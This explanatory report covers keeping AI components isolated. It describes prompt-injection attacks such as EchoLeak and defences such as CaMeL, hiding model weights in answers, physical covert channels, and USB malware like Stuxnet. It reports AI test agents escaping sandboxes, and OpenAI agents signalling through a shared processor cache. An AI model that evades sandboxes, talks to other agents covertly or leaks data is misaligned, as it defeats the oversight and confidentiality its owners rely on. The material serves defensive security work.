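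Accounts of Anthropic's response differ. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expanded restrictions on live internet access and discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the company cut off access for all internal evaluations. Both say the measure is temporary, until Anthropic trusts its safeguards. Neither mentions removing network hardware or every connected service, so on this evidence it is a policy restriction.

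Anthropic also built tools that detect and block this kind of behaviour, and said the tools stopped all of the reported cases in tests. As with OpenAI's replay, the developers already knew about those cases. Anthropic plans to move the agents it uses internally to central infrastructure with stronger isolation.

### Does this count against removing network access?

The services in OpenAI's test were connected, and the company had only restricted what they could do. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's requirement to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". That wording permits authorised connections for particular purposes, and the agents found flaws in those connections. These events therefore don't show that removing network access fails against capable models, because nothing had been removed at the network layer.

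The results don't show that structural absence would have succeeded either, but they do show that its location matters. A virtual machine without a network interface has no connection of its own, but the agents found ways out of virtual machines, and the server it runs on may be online. To close the route through connected services to an attacker this strong, the owner would have to remove the connections of the server and everything it can contact.

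*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security specialists said in July that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that air-gapped test environments may be necessary. Others doubt that the extra security would justify the cost.

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own training once the model has wider access. That conclusion is reasonable for a company whose sandboxes depend on connected services, but the incident is weaker evidence about sandboxes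 without such services.

The November post also describes network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". In October, OpenAI had said it still needed connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Unless it has since removed those connections, the cutoff has exceptions. Anyone judging such a claim can ask for a list of the services the system may still contact, and of everything those services can contact in turn.

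## Can information leave through the component's own output?

A component that can contact nothing must still return an answer to be useful, and the person or program that receives it may be online. A chat window that displays the answer, a program that emails it and an employee who pastes it into a website can each carry data out.

A leak through the component's output is fast if the recipient acts on what the answer contains, and usually slower if somebody hides the data in ordinary-looking text.

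### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or developer didn't intend. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the instructions, from indirect injection, in which an attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the model reads during a task.

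Indirect prompt injection matters more here because the attacker needs no access to the computer. Whoever wrote a document can attack the offline component that summarises it. If the model has no tools, the attack can only change what it writes, so the attacker also needs a program that acts on that text.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain this data by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

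The email looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and put an image link in its answer whose web address contained confidential data. The chat window automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent out the address with the data in it. The employee didn't have to click anything and saw at most a broken image.

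The model didn't open that connection. The chat window did, because it treated part of the model's output as something to fetch.

Microsoft had three defences against this kind of attack: a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove external links from answers, and a rule that the window could load images only from approved domains. The attack got past all three. The classifier missed the email because it read like a request addressed to a person, the filter missed the link because of its format, and one of the approved domains belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, which made it an unplanned broker.

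Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's infrastructure, so a company watching its own computers might have seen nothing.

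Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, though only researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that put data from the user's inbox into a link but leaked it only if the user clicked. EchoLeak mainly removed the need for that click.

### Limiting what an answer can do

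The simplest defence is for the application to treat every answer as plain text. It displays the characters but doesn't load images, make addresses clickable or run commands. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. Like deleting Log4j's lookup class, treating answers as plain text removes a capability, so it doesn't require a list of every form a link can take. Users lose pictures and clickable sources, and they can still copy an address into a browser.

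A stricter option is to accept only a fixed set of answers. If a component sorts emails into eight folders, the receiving program can reject anything except a number from 1 to 8. Each answer then carries at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. Over 1,000 emails, that is still up to 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. To read them, an attacker would have to see which email went into which folder. This method works for sorting and scoring, but not for writing summaries.

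Reddy and Gujral also suggest keeping emails from outsiders apart from internal documents in the prompt. If Copilot had never combined the two, EchoLeak would have failed, but Copilot would also have missed some emails the employee needed.

### CaMeL

Some assistants have to both read strangers' documents and send messages. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides these jobs between two models. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

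Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to be sent to Anna. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Anna. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program, passing the notes and the summary between steps without showing them to the privileged model, and tracks where each value came from.

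If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send the staff list to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it. But it can only write a strange summary, because the program has no step for sending anything else and the summary can't add one. An attacker has a better chance if the user asks for the summary to be sent to whatever address is in the notes. For such cases, the interpreter can check a policy before each tool call, such as one that forbids sending private data to people who aren't authorised to read it.

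CaMeL's quarantined model is like an offline component whose output goes to a connected program. CaMeL sets in advance what that program may do with the output.

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half, compared with 82.7 per cent for an agent without a defence. *ATrust* (2026), which also used a second benchmark, reports no successful attacks and a drop of about 34 percentage points in its measure of usefulness. These figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which called CaMeL's task performance comparable. However, all three later papers present rival defences, and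 *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences, one of them Ma's own, against attacks that adapt. A language model rewrote each injection up to six times, depending on whether the previous versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack but let 28 per cent of the adapted ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection doesn't change where a value came from, so it shouldn't help against CaMeL as long as the policies are right.

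Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, found a smaller but still substantial loss of performance. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to write the program before seeing the data. If the notes refer to a second file, an ordinary agent can open it, but CaMeL can open it only if the program already allows for that.

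They also tested systems in which several agents, each protected by CaMeL, give each other tasks. The average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The average is a poor guide to any one model, because without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, while 36.1 per cent of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. In every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL, one agent had copied untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as instructions. When the agents sent instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded.

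CaMeL is also much weaker against false information than against false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that about a quarter of attacks that planted misleading data still worked against it.

### One-way links and guards

If the recipient is on a different network, the owner can also control the link between the two with a data diode, a device that carries data in one direction only. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no fibre leading back. Because the hardware cannot carry data in the other direction, no setting or software flaw can reverse the flow.

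A diode that points inward protects confidentiality, because documents and updates can reach an offline model but the model's answers can't leave the inner network, where staff read them on a screen. If the diode points outward, a power station can send sensor readings to a model in an office, but nobody in the office can send commands back. This protects the station's integrity but not its confidentiality.

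A data diode doesn't suit a component that receives questions and returns answers over the same link, because that link must carry data in both directions. Even one-way transfers need special software, because ordinary network connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Without that confirmation, the sender can't detect lost data, so it has to repeat data or add error correction.

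A guard is a checkpoint between two networks that inspects the content passing through it. Guards are older than firewalls. One early design let emails out of a classified system only after a person had reviewed them. Later guards automate checks, such as those on the sender, recipient, security labels, file formats and forbidden phrases. Their builders keep the checking code small and separate from the code that handles network protocols, so that a failure in the protocol code can't let content bypass the check.

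A guard works well when the answers have a strict format, such as the folder numbers above. Free text is much harder to check, because a person or program looking for forbidden phrases won't notice a message encoded in the model's choice between "big" and "large".

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Steganography means hiding data in something that looks innocent. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, every sentence that could use either word can carry one bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a model an attacker could steal this way from a company that sells access to it.

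In this threat model, the attacker fully controls the inference server and can write anything into its responses. An outside accomplice sends questions as a customer and collects the answers. The server can send data only through its responses, and every response must belong to a logged question. The attacker can't use side channels or steal the hardware.

The defence relies on the program deriving the model's "random" choices from a number called a seed. The same model with the same question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens again. A gateway logs each question, response and seed. A separate server, which the attacker doesn't control, then checks a random selection of responses against a trusted copy of the model. If the attacker wrote "large" where the model would have chosen "big", the tokens won't match. The check takes less computing time than writing the response did,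 because the trusted copy can process the finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this affects about 2 per cent of tokens. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data among these differences.

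If the check would accept k tokens at some position, the attacker can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Without any check, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would allow 17 bits at every position. If the check accepts two tokens at 2 per cent of positions and one everywhere else, the attacker can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average, or about 0.1 per cent of the 17. The measured bound is looser because a check that strict would flag too many honest responses.

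They tested four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 10⁻² in its abstract but as 10⁻² per cent in its body. These figures differ by a factor of 100, which would matter a great deal to whoever investigates the alarms.

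Their example is a 1 TB model on a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could steal the model in about a day. If stolen data is limited to 0.5 per cent of that capacity, only 5 GB can leave each day, so the theft takes 200 days, or longer under a tighter limit. By then the company may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

The check detects theft but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who ignores the limit can send data quickly until somebody responds to the alarm. The company could prevent this by holding back responses until they pass the check, but that would delay them. The check also can't expose a backdoored model, because the trusted copy would behave the same way, and it doesn't cover the side channels that the threat model excludes.

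### Compressing the weights first

The 200-day figure also assumes that the attacker sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims that an attacker could make them 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. Companies typically compress models by a factor of up to four, but they need the result to run efficiently, while an attacker can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore.

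The method divides the weights into small groups, finds a limited number of typical groups, and replaces each real group with a reference to the typical group it most resembles. It then repeats this for the remaining error. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little further to repair the damage from compression.

Brown and colleagues applied this compression to Qwen2-1.5B, a small model whose weights normally take 16 bits each. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight (about 14 times smaller) and trained it further to repair the damage, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received far less repair training. They suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but they base this only on how closely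 the restored weights match the originals and didn't test whether the restored model still works.

To estimate how long a theft takes, they use a simple formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days, M the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the output per account per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the output that can be hidden data. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth, based on earlier work that hid up to 5 bits in each word. With compression by a factor of 32, the formula gives these results:

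| Daily output per account | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |

The paper's claim that compression cuts the time needed for the theft from months to days therefore applies to a service that also produces images. For text alone, compression cuts the time from 16 years to six months. If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, that reduction raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2 to 83 per cent.

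Compression also shortens the time an attacker needs when output is checked against a trusted copy. In the example from Rinberg and colleagues, compressing the weights 16-fold cuts that time from 200 days to about 12, and 100-fold compression cuts it to two. The check still slows the attacker by the same factor, but a company can no longer count on having months to respond.

The factor of 200 may overstate how much the check slows theft. It assumes that without the check, an attacker could fill all the traffic with stolen data, but this would look like gibberish and simple filters could catch it. If the text has to be readable and only a tenth of it can be hidden data, the uncompressed theft takes ten days without the check, so the check slows it about 20-fold.

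Brown and colleagues also looked at defences. Training the model to be harder to compress helped by only 3 to 10 per cent. They found that hiding a watermark in the weights needs few resources and is promising. However, a watermark helps to trace a stolen model and doesn't stop the theft, and they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. They describe limiting how much data the servers may send as one of the most effective measures.

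### Small secrets leave quickly

A local component sends far less data than a busy service. Suppose the component writes 50 tokens a second, and an attacker who has tampered with the program hides one bit in each token, leaking 50 bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 5 seconds, within a few paragraphs of text. A 1 TB model, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 5,000 years, or 50 years after 100-fold compression.

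A slow output therefore protects large weights very well but barely protects keys. Even if a check reduced the hidden data to 0.02 bits per token, the component would leak the whole key in just over four minutes of writing.

The attacker also has to see the text. The hidden bits don't reach the attacker if the user just reads the answer on the screen and closes the window, but if the user publishes it as a blog post, anyone who knows the code can read them.

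The best protection for a key is to keep it where the component can't read it, for example by limiting the component to a few folders, as llamafile's `--confine-reads` option does. That isn't possible for the documents the component has to work on, and some of their secrets are even smaller than a key, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, which takes only one bit to reveal.

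## How much can leak through sound, radio waves and shared hardware?

A working computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and the current it draws varies. All of these depend partly on what the computer is doing, so someone who measures them may learn about the data inside, even if the machine has no network card and nobody carries its answers out of the room.

In a covert channel, malicious code deliberately varies a machine's noise, heat or light to send a message. In a side channel, an observer measures the machine during normal use and works out what it was processing. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, likewise notes that only a covert channel needs a compromised device. Keeping malicious code off a machine therefore prevents covert channels but not side channels.

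### What a covert channel requires

*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) demonstrates one way for malicious code to send an encryption key out of a computer that has no network card. The code usually reaches such a machine in a file that somebody carried in. Once it has found the key, it writes to memory in bursts, with activity standing for 1 and a pause for 0. Data moving between the processor and memory produces weak radio waves, so a receiver a few metres away can record the pattern, and a program turns it back into the key.

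The attacker needs malicious code on the machine, a receiver in range and enough time, so the owner can block the channel by ruling out any one of them.

The sending code has to control what the hardware does and when. A language model that only writes text can't do this, but an agent that runs its own programs in a sandbox might. Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't prevent this, and neither does using a virtual machine. Guri ran the sending program in a virtual machine and still measured an error rate below 1 per cent, although heavy activity on the host or in a neighbouring virtual machine could disrupt the signal.

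An accomplice can bring the receiver, or the receiver can be a phone or watch infected without its owner's knowledge. In the second case, the attacker has to compromise two devices and hope that they come within range of each other. The receiver also needs a way to pass the data on, which a phone has as soon as it gets a signal.

Time matters because the machine has to stay switched on, infected and within range until the message is complete.

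### Experiments from 2014 to 2026

Many of these channels come from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where Mordechai Guri has worked on them for more than a decade. In AirHopper (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014), malware uses a computer's display to produce FM radio signals, which an infected phone receives. BitWhisper (2015) makes a computer run hot or cool so that the heat sensors in a neighboring computer can read the message. PowerHammer (2019) varies the current that a computer draws, which a sensor on the power line detects.

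Newer channels mostly use parts that earlier defences left in place. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) describes a way to leak data from machines whose owners have removed the speakers. Electronic components in a screen vibrate slightly, and the pattern on the screen affects the pitch, so malware can produce faint tones by displaying black and white stripes. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) uses ordinary speakers to play sounds too high for people to hear and an infected smartwatch to receive them.

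The newest channel, *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), uses the computer's control over its USB devices. Malware sends data by repeatedly switching a plugged-in phone's charging on and off, and an app on the phone reads the sequence. The malware can also disable and re-enable a USB mouse, which turns the mouse's light off and on for a person or camera to read.

| Channel | Medium | Distance | Bits per second | Conditions |
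|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (2014) | Radio from the display | 1 to 7 m | 104 to 480 | Malware on a nearby phone |
| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat | Adjacent computers | 1 to 8 per hour | Heat sensors in the receiving computer |
| PowerHammer (2019) | Electric current | Along the power line | 10 or 1,000 | Sensor on the wiring |
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio from the memory | 3 m at the fast rate, 7 m at the slow one | 1,000 or 100 | Radio receiver and antenna |
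| PIXHELL (2024) | Sound from the screen | About 2 m | 5 to 20 | Stripes visible on the screen |
| SmartAttack (2025) | Ultrasound from speakers | Tested at 1 to 9 m | 5 to 50 | Malware on a smartwatch |
| SPECTER (2026) | Charging of a phone | Phone plugged in | 0.2 to 0.25 | Administrator rights, and an app on the phone or a view of its screen |
| SPECTER (2026) | Light on a mouse | Line of sight | 1 | Administrator rights on the Windows laptop tested |

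AirHopper reports a speed of 13 to 60 bytes per second, or 104 to 480 bits per second. The rates for BitWhisper and PowerHammer come from a comparison by Choi and colleagues. PowerHammer's faster rate needs a sensor close to the computer's socket, while the slower one works from the building's main electrical panel.

These figures are not upper limits for each medium. A mouse light is slow because Windows has to disable and re-enable the whole device each time. But a hard drive's activity light, used by an earlier channel called LED-it-GO, can flicker far more often. For radio, Guri found that error rates mostly exceeded 5 per cent at 5,000 bits per second and above, but other equipment may do better. The title of a 2020 paper calls its channel, BitJabber, the world's fastest electromagnetic covert channel.

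### How reliable are these figures?

The fastest rates in the table usually come with errors, which slow an attacker down but offer little protection. At 1,000 bits per second and 3 metres, RAMBO got 2 to 4 per cent of bits wrong on the three computers in the test. If each bit has an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a 256-bit key arrives with about eight errors on average, and the chance that it arrives intact is about 1 in 2,400. If the malware sends every bit five times and the receiver takes the majority value, that chance rises to about 94 per cent, and the transmission takes 1.3 seconds.

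SmartAttack's results need more caution. When a laptop sent data at 50 bits per second, the signal was completely lost at 8 metres but had no errors at 9. Guri suggests that echoes may explain the recovery. Each measurement may also have covered only 24 bits, since almost all the reported error rates are multiples of one twenty-fourth. If so, measuring no errors rules out only error rates above about 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results at the slowest setting, 5 bits per second, are more convincing, because the laptop's signal had no errors at any of the nine distances.

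Choi and colleagues report that their channel depends on the equipment. They tried five kinds of USB device on two computers. On the Windows laptop, the mouse, webcam and hub worked, but the keyboard and headset adapter did not. None of the five worked on the Ubuntu desktop. They also detected the signal by radio, but only with the antenna touching the USB cable, and they didn't measure error rates.

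These are all laboratory results, and the researchers controlled both the sender and the receiver. A real attacker would have to make the channel work on a machine they may never have seen, without being able to adjust anything at the other end. But the distances depend partly on the receiver. Guri used a simple antenna that anyone can buy, so an intelligence service with a better one might receive the signal from further away.

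### Small secrets and large models

At 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to send. A 1 MB document is 8 million bits and takes about 2.2 hours. A large model with 1 TB of weights takes about 250 years. Slower channels stretch these times accordingly:

| What leaves | 0.2 bits per second (SPECTER, phone) | 20 bits per second (PIXHELL) | 1,000 bits per second (RAMBO) |
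|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 21 minutes | 13 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 MB document | 15 months | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 GB model | 1,300 years | 13 years | 3 months |
| 1 TB of weights | 1.3 million years | 13,000 years | 250 years |

As with data hidden in a component's answers, slow channels are a far greater threat to small secrets than to large models. Even at the slowest rate in this table, malware can leak a key if it runs undisturbed for about an hour.

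Typed text is also small. Guri allows 16 bits for each key press, so RAMBO's slow setting of 100 bits per second can carry about six key presses per second, faster than most people type. A 200-character question to a local AI component is 1,600 bits at eight bits per character, which PIXHELL could send in 80 seconds. These channels matter to an owner who uses an offline component because the questions are confidential, even though the model itself is safe from them.

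The 250-year estimate depends on the channel's rate and the size of the weights, and both could change in the attacker's favour. With the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues claim is possible, the theft would take two and a half years. If the channel were also 100 times faster than RAMBO, it would take nine days. Nobody has demonstrated this combination, and the receiver would have to stay within range throughout, but owners of very valuable weights shouldn't assume the 250-year estimate will hold.

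### Measuring a model from outside

Side channels work without malicious code, and researchers have used them to copy models. A neural network is made of layers that differ in type and size, so the chip's electrical activity changes as it processes each one. A probe held close to the chip records this activity as a changing electromagnetic signal, and an attacker can compare it with recordings of known layers to identify the ones in the network.

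TPUXtract, published in 2024, used this approach to recover the layer structure of neural networks running on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip that runs models inside other devices. BarraCUDA recovered weights from neural networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which serve a similar purpose. To find a weight, the attacker guesses its value, predicts how the chip's activity should vary as it multiplies that weight by different inputs, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the measurements. Both attacks work without a network connection, but they need physical access to the device and many careful measurements. These requirements offer little protection if the device is on sale, since an attacker can buy one and measure it for weeks.

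An attacker who can open a server may be able to copy data directly instead of interpreting faint signals. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, in which an observer attached to the PCIe bus, the connection between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor, recorded the passing data and rebuilt the neural network from it alone, without any loss. Strictly speaking, this is wiretapping rather than a side channel, because the bus carries the weights themselves.

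The program loads all the weights across the bus when it starts, so an attacker who can read the bus gets the whole model in the time it takes to load, rather than at the rate of a slow channel. Most programs also store weights in large unbroken blocks and read them in the same order every time, so the attacker can work out from the raw bytes where one layer ends and the next begins.

A machine's owner can encrypt the data on the bus with confidential computing, which runs the program in a protected enclave that covers both processors. According to Jain and colleagues, this slows inference by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and most companies run their models without it. Even with confidential computing, someone who can physically probe the graphics processor's memory could read the weights, because the hardware controls who may read that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The processor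 needs the weights too often and too quickly for the hardware to encrypt them.

CloakLM defends against attackers who see raw memory or bus traffic from outside. It scatters the weights across memory, reorders them and limits bus transfer speed, so a copy looks jumbled to anyone without the layout. Jain and colleagues report that models run almost as fast as before, and describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who controls the operating system can read the layout and undo the scrambling.

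### Programs that share a processor

A covert channel only needs to reach another program on the same computer if that program has network access. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When one program fills the cache, it pushes out another program's data, which then takes longer to load. A program that isn't allowed to communicate can therefore signal a 1 by filling the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone, while a cooperating program detects the signal by timing its own reads. This is similar to Lampson's method of measuring the computer's speed, but faster.

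According to Engadget, this is how OpenAI's test agents passed messages through a shared processor in 2026.

A cache channel works without any program opening a connection, so a system-call filter that only blocks connections doesn't stop it. Removing the machine's network card stops the data from going any further over a network, but removing network access from one process doesn't if the receiving program is still online. Because both ends run at processor speed, cache channels can also be much faster than channels that use sound or heat, and can leak more than small secrets.

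The surest defence is to run the offline component on a processor that no connected program uses. An owner who can't afford a separate machine can clear the cache whenever the processor switches between programs, or give each program its own part of the cache. Both methods slow the programs somewhat, and neither protects everything else that the programs share.

### Distance, shielding and removing parts

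Distance weakens every channel that travels through the air. In the RAMBO experiments, the signal's strength relative to background noise fell from 38 decibels at half a metre to 8 decibels at 7 metres, a thousandfold drop in power. Military standards in the United States and NATO require separate zones for equipment that handles secrets and ban radio receivers nearby. A company can do something similar by banning phones and smartwatches from the room. This takes up space and annoys people, and it works only if everyone obeys, including visitors.

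Distance protects less against channels that follow a wire. PowerHammer's signal travels along the building's wiring, so an attacker may be able to measure it from outside the room.

A metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, blocks radio waves very well. Guri reports that copper about a millimetre thick weakens the electric field by more than 100 decibels, which leaves less than one ten-billionth of the signal's power, but he considers this too expensive for most computers. Slowly changing magnetic fields can also pass through metal that stops radio waves. The same survey of neurotechnology lists a method that uses a magnetic field to extract data from a computer inside a Faraday cage. A similar channel called MAGNETO reaches at most 5 bits per second, according to Choi and colleagues. At that rate it could send an encryption key in under a minute, but it is far too slow to copy an AI model.

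Removing parts works only against the channels that need them. Without speakers, a computer can't send ultrasound to a smartwatch as in SmartAttack, but malware can still use the noise of the screen, fans, hard drive or power supply. These substitutes tend to be worse for the attacker. PIXHELL, which uses screen noise, reaches about 2 metres, and its stripes are visible, so the malware has to wait until nobody is looking or dim the picture. At the lowest brightness, the signal drops from 33–37 decibels above the background noise to 4–6. PIXHELL can't work on a server without a screen.

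Removing the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware is worthwhile because it takes away the fast and reliable ways to connect without a cable. It has no effect on RAMBO, because those radio waves come from the memory, which the owner can't remove.

Monitoring for these signals is difficult. Guri tried to detect RAMBO by watching for unusual memory activity and got many false alarms, because hundreds of processes and threads use memory constantly. Microphones that listen for ultrasound may be set off by motion sensors and industrial machines. The computer can also interfere with RAMBO's signal by adding random memory operations, but this slows the computer down, and malware with enough privileges can switch the interference off. Monitoring from outside the computer is harder to tamper with, but it costs more and also produces false alarms.

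SPECTER should be easier to notice. The mouse stops working while its light is off, and the computer can log each time a device is disabled. Choi and colleagues suggest watching for repeated changes to the same device, but they haven't tested a detector. A list of approved USB devices wouldn't help much, because the channel works with an ordinary, unmodified mouse.

### Has anyone used these channels in a real attack?

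It isn't clear that anyone has used a physical covert channel in a real attack. Guri writes that more than 25 known pieces of malware have targeted air-gapped or highly secured networks, including Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ, but he doesn't connect any of them with such a channel. The ones he describes in detail spread on USB drives, as did the malware that the security company Kaspersky reported in 2023. The headline of a news article cited in *PIXHELL Attack* describes USB devices as "the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems".

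The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. A radio signal leaves no file, and an owner who isn't looking for the signal won't find it. Intelligence services, which have the best reasons to use such a channel, don't publish their methods.

A simpler reason to expect few cases is that if malware came in on a USB stick that people keep carrying back and forth, the stolen data can leave on the same stick. A 64 GB stick holds as much as RAMBO could send in 16 years. Attackers who can use the stick have little reason to put a radio receiver within a few metres of the machine, so physical covert channels matter most to owners who have already blocked that route.

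## What can an attacker do through the files that are carried in?

An isolated machine still takes in files. People install and update its software and copy models and documents onto it, and technicians occasionally plug in laptops to repair it. Most of these people are honest, but they rarely know everything on the USB stick they carry in. Attackers have been reaching isolated machines this way for about twenty years.

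An attacker can carry out sabotage through a file even if nothing comes back out of the system. Stealing documents also requires a way to get them out.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Engineers program such controllers with Siemens's Step 7 software on Windows computers. According to a 2011 dossier on the worm by the security company Symantec, these computers are often not connected to the internet or even to the internal network.

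The worm could cross that gap on a USB stick. From March 2010, it used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts (.lnk files that point to a program). Windows ran the attackers' code while determining which icon to display, so a user only had to open the folder. On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet changed the code on the controllers and hid the changes. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* reports that the attack destroyed many centrifuges.

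The worm didn't need to send anything out of the plant to work. According to Symantec, the attackers built all the sabotage functions into it because the target computer probably couldn't communicate with them. Infected machines passed newer versions of the worm to each other over the local network.

When Stuxnet found an internet connection, it reported to a server. Symantec monitored that traffic and counted about 100,000 infected machines by late September 2010, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The count leaves out every machine that couldn't connect, including the kind the worm was built to attack.

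How Stuxnet first reached its target is still partly unknown. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and from 3,280 samples Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. In one case, the same USB stick infected three computers. Symantec suggests that a contractor or insider may have brought the worm into the target facility, knowingly or not, but labels this speculation. It also assumes that the attackers first obtained the plant's design documents, since every installation is different. If so, the worm could carry out the sabotage without sending data out only because an earlier theft had already got the plans out of the plant.

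### Seventeen frameworks and one kind of drive

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them spied and used USB drives to move data. More than three quarters used malicious shortcuts or autorun files, which tell Windows to start a program when a drive is plugged in. About half could only send data outwards, so the attackers had to decide beforehand what to steal. ESET found no case of malware using sound, radio or any other covert physical channel.

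The USB result is strong because it holds across frameworks written up to 15 years apart by different groups. The result about spying is weaker because ESET counted only malware with a hidden channel between the isolated machine and the attacker, which excludes malware that enters, does damage and sends nothing back. ESET also learns about new malware largely from reports sent by its products, and isolated machines don't send any. Several of the frameworks had been active for years before anybody described them.

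Even malware that steals nothing important can take a long time to remove. In 2008, a worm entered the network of United States Central Command through a drive inserted into a laptop and reached classified networks. The Pentagon took nearly a year to remove it, according to a presentation from Ben-Gurion University.

### GoldenJackal

A group called GoldenJackal built two sets of tools for attacking isolated machines within five years. ESET found the first at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where the group used it from 2019. ESET found the second at a government organisation in the European Union, which the group attacked repeatedly between May 2022 and March 2024.

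The embassy attack needed an infected computer with internet access and a USB drive that people carried between it and an isolated computer. On the first trip, the drive brought malware to the isolated computer, probably disguised as a folder so that somebody would click on it. A program called GoldenDealer then wrote a description of that computer onto the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server and received more programs, which it hid on the drive. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, those programs ran without a click because GoldenDealer was already there.

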